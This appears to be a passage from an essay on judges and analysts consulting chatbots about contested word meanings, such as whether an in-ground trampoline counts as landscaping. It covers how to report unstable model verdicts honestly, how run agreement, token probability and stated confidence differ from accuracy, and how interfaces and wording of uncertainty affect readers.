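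Part of the answer is practical, since a model can start afresh with every wording and a judge can't. Judges are also subject to other safeguards. They have to give reasons, withdraw from a case when there is a conflict of interest, and accept that a higher court may reverse the ruling. Juries usually give no reasons, but Grimmelman and colleagues argue that people accept their verdicts because they trust the deliberation behind them, and nobody would accept a coin toss instead, however much money it saved. A model has no comparable process, so the case for trusting it has to come from testing.

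The objection does succeed against anyone who holds a model to a higher standard than another tool in the same role. If a judge uses a chatbot as one source among several, the way judges use a dictionary, it shouldn't have to meet the standard for a deciding factor. Asking judges to explain why they chose one dictionary over another could also reduce the double standard.

The other objection, which has some merit, is that requiring stable verdicts excludes the hard cases, where people most want help. A verdict is unstable when the margin is close to zero, so a test that rejects unstable verdicts will reject most verdicts on hard cases. The model would be left deciding cases that a person could often have settled in a minute.

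That can still be useful to an office with a backlog of routine claims. A model that abstains in a hard case can also still be useful. Waldon and colleagues suggest using models to challenge a judge's reading of a text without giving the models authority over the answer. A model that produces arguments for coverage on one run and against it on the next could do that job well. The judge loses a verdict that another synonym might have reversed, but that verdict probably wouldn't have helped.

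The failed test does not show that the policy is ambiguous, though. American courts often interpret an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it, so Snell's lawyer could argue that if the models' answers vary, "landscaping" must be ambiguous and Snell should win. But a model's answer can flip because of a bias toward "yes" or toward option A, which has nothing to do with the meaning of "landscaping." In Scher's small test, GPT-4 Turbo did no better than chance even at judging whether a text was ambiguous. A judge who wanted to apply the rule against the insurer would have to find the ambiguity in the policy itself.

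## Reporting an unstable verdict honestly

A reader who sees only a model's verdict can't tell whether a second run or a different wording would change it. The person who ran the test has to supply that information, and much of it is lost unless they record it at the time.

### What to disclose

| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact prompts, with any hidden instructions and earlier conversation | A stock phrase earlier in the text can change the verdict |
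| Every wording tried, who wrote it and how they checked that it asks the same thing | A list of only the successful wordings conceals prompt shopping |
| The model, its version and the date | Companies change and withdraw models |
| The temperature and other settings, or a statement that they are unknown | The same margin produces different splits at different temperatures |
| The number of runs of each wording, and whether each began in a new chat | 200 runs of one wording give no information about other wordings |
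| The full count of verdicts, including refusals and "it depends" | 35 "yes", 25 "no" and 40 refusals become "58% yes" if someone drops the refusals |
| The rule for turning a reply into a verdict | Two careful readers could classify Bard's trampoline reply differently |
| The replies themselves | Readers can apply their own rule and look for patterns the tester missed |

Researchers who label text with models have drawn up similar lists. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) recommends reporting all wordings and how the researcher established their equivalence, and putting the raw outputs in an open repository. The GUIDE-LLM checklist has 14 core items, including whether conversation history carried over between requests. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) goes through that checklist item by item and acknowledges that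 the full text of replies was saved for only some batches and that the model names it used may later refer to different models.

Many studies disclose less. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that researchers reported their models and settings inconsistently and often left out how they extracted answers from the models' output, including how they handled refusals. Readers then can't rule out the scoring errors described earlier, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* calls "right answer, wrong score".

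Missing records can be impossible to replace. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Nobody had logged the exact model versions or the times of the runs, so a change in the models might have explained the results. Ding had to repeat part of the experiment with model versions identified by date to make that explanation less likely.

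### Four numbers that look alike

Suppose a model explains its reasoning about the trampoline and then answers "yes" in 60% of runs. In one of those runs, the token "yes" has a probability of 95% when the model writes its verdict. When asked how sure it is, the model writes "90%". A careless report could present any of these three percentages as the chance that the verdict is right.

| Number | In the example | What it measures |
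|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 60% | How often these prompts and settings produce "yes" |
| Token probability | 95% | How likely "yes" was as the next token, after the reasoning in that run |
| Stated confidence | 90% | The number the model writes when asked |
| Chance of being right | Unknown | How often verdicts like this one match a chosen standard |

With enough runs, the first two numbers will match if the model gives its verdict straight after the prompt and the temperature is 1. Here they differ because the model reasons first.

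The last number requires comparing earlier verdicts with an outside standard. The score is well calibrated if about 80% of verdicts scored at 80% match the standard, and the same holds at other scores.

### How well the numbers match accuracy

Agreement between runs is a weak guide to accuracy on hard questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Ding found that at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs agreed in 77% of the tests. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those tests. Runs of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, but the model was about as accurate. Results were similar in a check of Claude models on 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 was more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for Sonnet.

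These error rates would be much lower on easy questions, a few of the GPQA answer keys may be wrong, and the models are no longer the latest. But the finding is enough to show that an answer given in nine runs out of ten can't be assumed to have a 90% chance of being right.

An answer's token probability depends heavily on the prompt used to measure it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five small open-weight models and four sets of questions, the average token score for the same answers was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced them. In eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed which was better calibrated, token probability or stated confidence. However, most of the answers were short free text. When the models only had to choose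 a letter, the effect was small for four of the five, so one-token verdicts may be less affected.

Stated confidence can also be unreliable. When Kim and Kang had the models rate answers, a correct answer received only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than a plausible wrong one, and in 46% of pairs the ratings were identical. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

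The format of the request also affects how much confidence a model expresses. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it had to give a number, but in only 14% when it used words. Training can make stated confidence more accurate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combined stated confidence with a vote over several runs and cut the average calibration error on unfamiliar kinds of questions from 30.5 to 18.2 percentage points. The remaining error is still nearly as large as the difference between 70% and 90% confidence.

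All these tests used questions with accepted answers. The best evidence on contested labels comes from *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), in which seven models labeled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The designs varied in whether the model judged both categories together, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. On average, stated confidence differed by 5 to 10 percentage points from how often the model repeated its label in another run or under another design, and by 11 to 22 points from how often people agreed with the label.

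Stated confidence therefore predicts the model's next answer better than it predicts what people would say. Even so, it may not identify which answers are unstable. If 90% of labels recur, a model that writes "90%" beside every tweet is correct on average, but its stated confidence doesn't show which labels will change.

Asking for confidence also changed the labels, raising the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 percentage points and lowering the share labeled hate speech by 1.0. A report that includes a model's confidence should show the prompt that asked for it, since the verdict might have been different without the request.

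Low confidence also isn't a reliable sign that people disagree about a case. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared six models' confidence with disagreement among five people who had rated the politeness of each text. The correlations were at most 0.14 in absolute value. Only positive correlations were statistically significant, so if anything the models were slightly more confident where people disagreed more.

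### What "right" means when people disagree

Suppose 60% of ordinary speakers call the trampoline job landscaping. If the majority's answer is the right one, a model could justifiably be 100% confident in "yes". If the standard is whether a randomly chosen speaker would agree, the correct figure is 60%. If the question is what Snell's policy covers, a court may need evidence that no survey contains. A claim of "90% confidence" has no clear meaning unless the report specifies which of these it refers to.

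*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that making a model's confidence more accurate against the majority label can make it less accurate against the label of a randomly chosen labeler. One simulation included ambiguous cases that 70% of labelers would put in one category. Temperature scaling, a common correction method, reduced the average error against the majority label from 3.3 to 1.1 percentage points but raised the error against a random labeler's label from 6.3 to 9.6 points. The method treated a 70% majority as unanimous, so it pushed the model's confidence towards 100%.

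For a contested question, the second standard is usually more informative because it preserves the disagreement. But it requires labels from several people for each case, and someone trying to classify a single trampoline probably doesn't have them.

### Three reports of one test

In the ten-wording test of the trampoline question, the model answered "yes" in 120 of 200 runs. The shortest report would be:

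> The AI says yes.

A claims manager who reads this will probably assume that the model's answer settles the question, without realizing that a colleague who picked one of the ten wordings at random and asked once would get "no" 40% of the time. The sentence also doesn't indicate that anyone ran the question more than once.

> The AI answered "yes" 60% of the time.

This is accurate but easy to misread. The manager might think there is a 60% chance that the job is landscaping, or that 60% of people would call it that. A lawyer might connect it with "more likely than not", the usual standard of proof in American civil cases, although that standard applies to disputed facts, not to how often a chatbot gives the same answer. Even a reader who understands that 60% is a share of runs will probably imagine a model that answers "yes" slightly more often than "no" however the question is worded,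 but none of the ten wordings produced a 60/40 split.

> The model gave no stable answer. On November 9, 2026, an analyst asked version 2.1 whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, in ten wordings, with 20 new chats per wording at a temperature of 1. It answered "yes" 120 times and "no" 80 times, with no refusals or qualified answers. Five wordings each got "yes" in 18 of 20 runs, and the other five each got it in 6 of 20. If these wordings are typical of how people ask, the share of "yes" answers across all such wordings is probably between 37% and 83%. The test does not show which answer is right. The appendix contains the wordings, the rule for classifying replies and all 200 replies.

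The version, date and temperature are invented, like the rest of the test. After reading this report, the manager should conclude that the verdict depends largely on the wording and that the model's answers are no good reason to pay or refuse the claim. The manager can also look up what the two groups of wordings have in common and judge whether they are really the same question.

The full report opens with its conclusion because a reader may stop after the first sentence. If it opened with "The model answered 'yes' 120 times", many readers would remember only the majority answer.

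Reported totals also need to reflect this instability. With 3,000 tweets, the usual 95% margin of error for the share of offensive tweets was 1.5 percentage points either way. When Reiter and colleagues also counted the variation between runs, task designs and models, the margin grew to 12.8 points. For hate speech, it grew from 1.7 to 17.7 points.

### What Newsom's appendix lets a reader check

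In his opinion in the Eleventh Circuit's *Deleon* case, Newsom discloses more than most people who consult a chatbot would. The appendix gives the exact question, the date (August 9, 2024) and all thirty replies in full. In the footnotes, he names the models, says he used the free versions and admits that he could not find their default settings. He also discloses his mistake of first repeating the question to Claude in the same chat.

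Readers who have the replies can test his conclusion that they share a "common core" of tangible force, applied by bodily contact or by a device or instrument. Most replies fit that description well, but four of Claude's ten also list blocking someone's path, which requires neither contact nor a device. This matters to the legal dispute because Judge Rosenbaum's opinion cites two cases from other circuits in which courts found physical restraint after robbers with guns blocked a victim's path or a bank's doors.

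The replies contain little about a pointed gun. Only one of the thirty contrasts physical restraint with verbal commands. An extra reply, generated at temperature 0 and reported only in a footnote, makes the contrast sharper by excluding "verbal commands or psychological tactics". A reader who had only Newsom's summary could not know that this passage, the closest to Deleon's case, came from a single extra run.

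The appendix can't show how the definition would change with another wording, because he used only one. It also doesn't give the exact model versions or a rule for deciding whether a reply belongs to the common core. Because he asked only for a definition, the replies don't show how often the models would have called Deleon's conduct restraint.

### One answer on the screen

Newsom had to open thirty chats because an ordinary chat window displays one answer at a time. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue that this design hides variation a judge needs to see. They also expect judges to consult chatbots mainly on close questions, after other methods have failed. Nobody has tested that prediction on judges, but child-protection workers have relied more on an algorithm's advice when they were less certain. If judges do the same,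 they will see only one answer in the cases where a second is most likely to differ.

Newsom's appendix in *Snell* included his chats, but Nielsen and colleagues could not tell from it when he had run them. Google had replaced Bard with Gemini three months before the court published the decision. In March 2025, Nielsen and colleagues sent his trampoline question ten times each to GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. GPT-4 answered "yes" eight times and leaned towards "yes" twice, while Gemini leaned towards "no" all ten times. Pooling the twenty replies would show an even split, although each model favoured the same answer every time.

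They used ChainForge, a free tool that sends a prompt, or variations of it, to several models as many times as the user chooses and saves the prompts and replies in a dated file. That file provides most of the items on the disclosure list, apart from judgments such as whether two wordings are equivalent.

A second tool colors sentences that have similar wording and similar positions in different replies. When Nielsen and colleagues repeated the *Deleon* question thirty times, every reply contained a sentence in the color that marked the core definition. The coloring makes Newsom's kind of comparison faster and easier for others to repeat. But it could mislead readers about verdicts, because "this is landscaping" and "this is not landscaping" have nearly the same wording and could get the same color. An alternative display, which fades repeated text and leaves the differences dark, would suit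 contested classification questions better.

Showing more replies can also mislead, because twenty matching replies look like independent support even if they all come from one model with one bias. Nielsen and colleagues cite an experiment by Swoopes and others, *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), as evidence that consistent but wrong replies can lead people to doubt their own correct beliefs. For a contested question, it would probably be better to group the replies by prompt wording and model, so that readers don't mistake agreement within one group for independent support. The paper by Nielsen and colleagues demonstrates the tools but doesn't test whether judges make better decisions with them.

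### How people read stated uncertainty

People respond to a model's stated uncertainty, though not always in useful ways. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.5 to 5.7 when it was low. Adding an explanation did not measurably change their confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedged wording made people more cautious about good and bad answers alike, so they accepted fewer answers without becoming more accurate.

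The level of detail at which uncertainty is shown matters too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which showing uncertainty for individual tokens made people agree with the AI more but didn't help them detect its errors. Showing it for the whole answer lowered their confidence in their own final answers. An intermediate level of detail led them to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because the checking seemed already done. A report on an unstable verdict should therefore include something the reader can act on, such as the prompt wordings that reversed it.

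Stating confidence in words is no safer than stating it in numbers. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that people can find percentages hard to interpret, but also differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean. Some fields have tried to solve this by defining each phrase. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%, "likely" for at least 66% and "about as likely as not" for 33% to 66%.

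Readers don't reliably adopt these definitions. In 2009, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por reported that people who read sentences from IPCC reports placed the phrases too close to 50%, reading "very likely" as less probable and "very unlikely" as more probable than the IPCC intended. Giving readers the table of definitions didn't fix this. Putting the numerical range beside the phrase in the sentence worked better, and a later study in 24 countries also supported that format.

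Fixed scales also differ. American intelligence agencies use "likely" for 55% to 80%, so a probability of 60% is "likely" in an intelligence report and "about as likely as not" in a climate report. Both scales describe the chance that a statement is true or an event will happen. The 60% in the trampoline test is a share of runs, so calling the job "likely to be landscaping" would be wrong on either scale. A report can instead say "Five wordings mostly got 'yes' and five mostly got 'no'" without using a scale.
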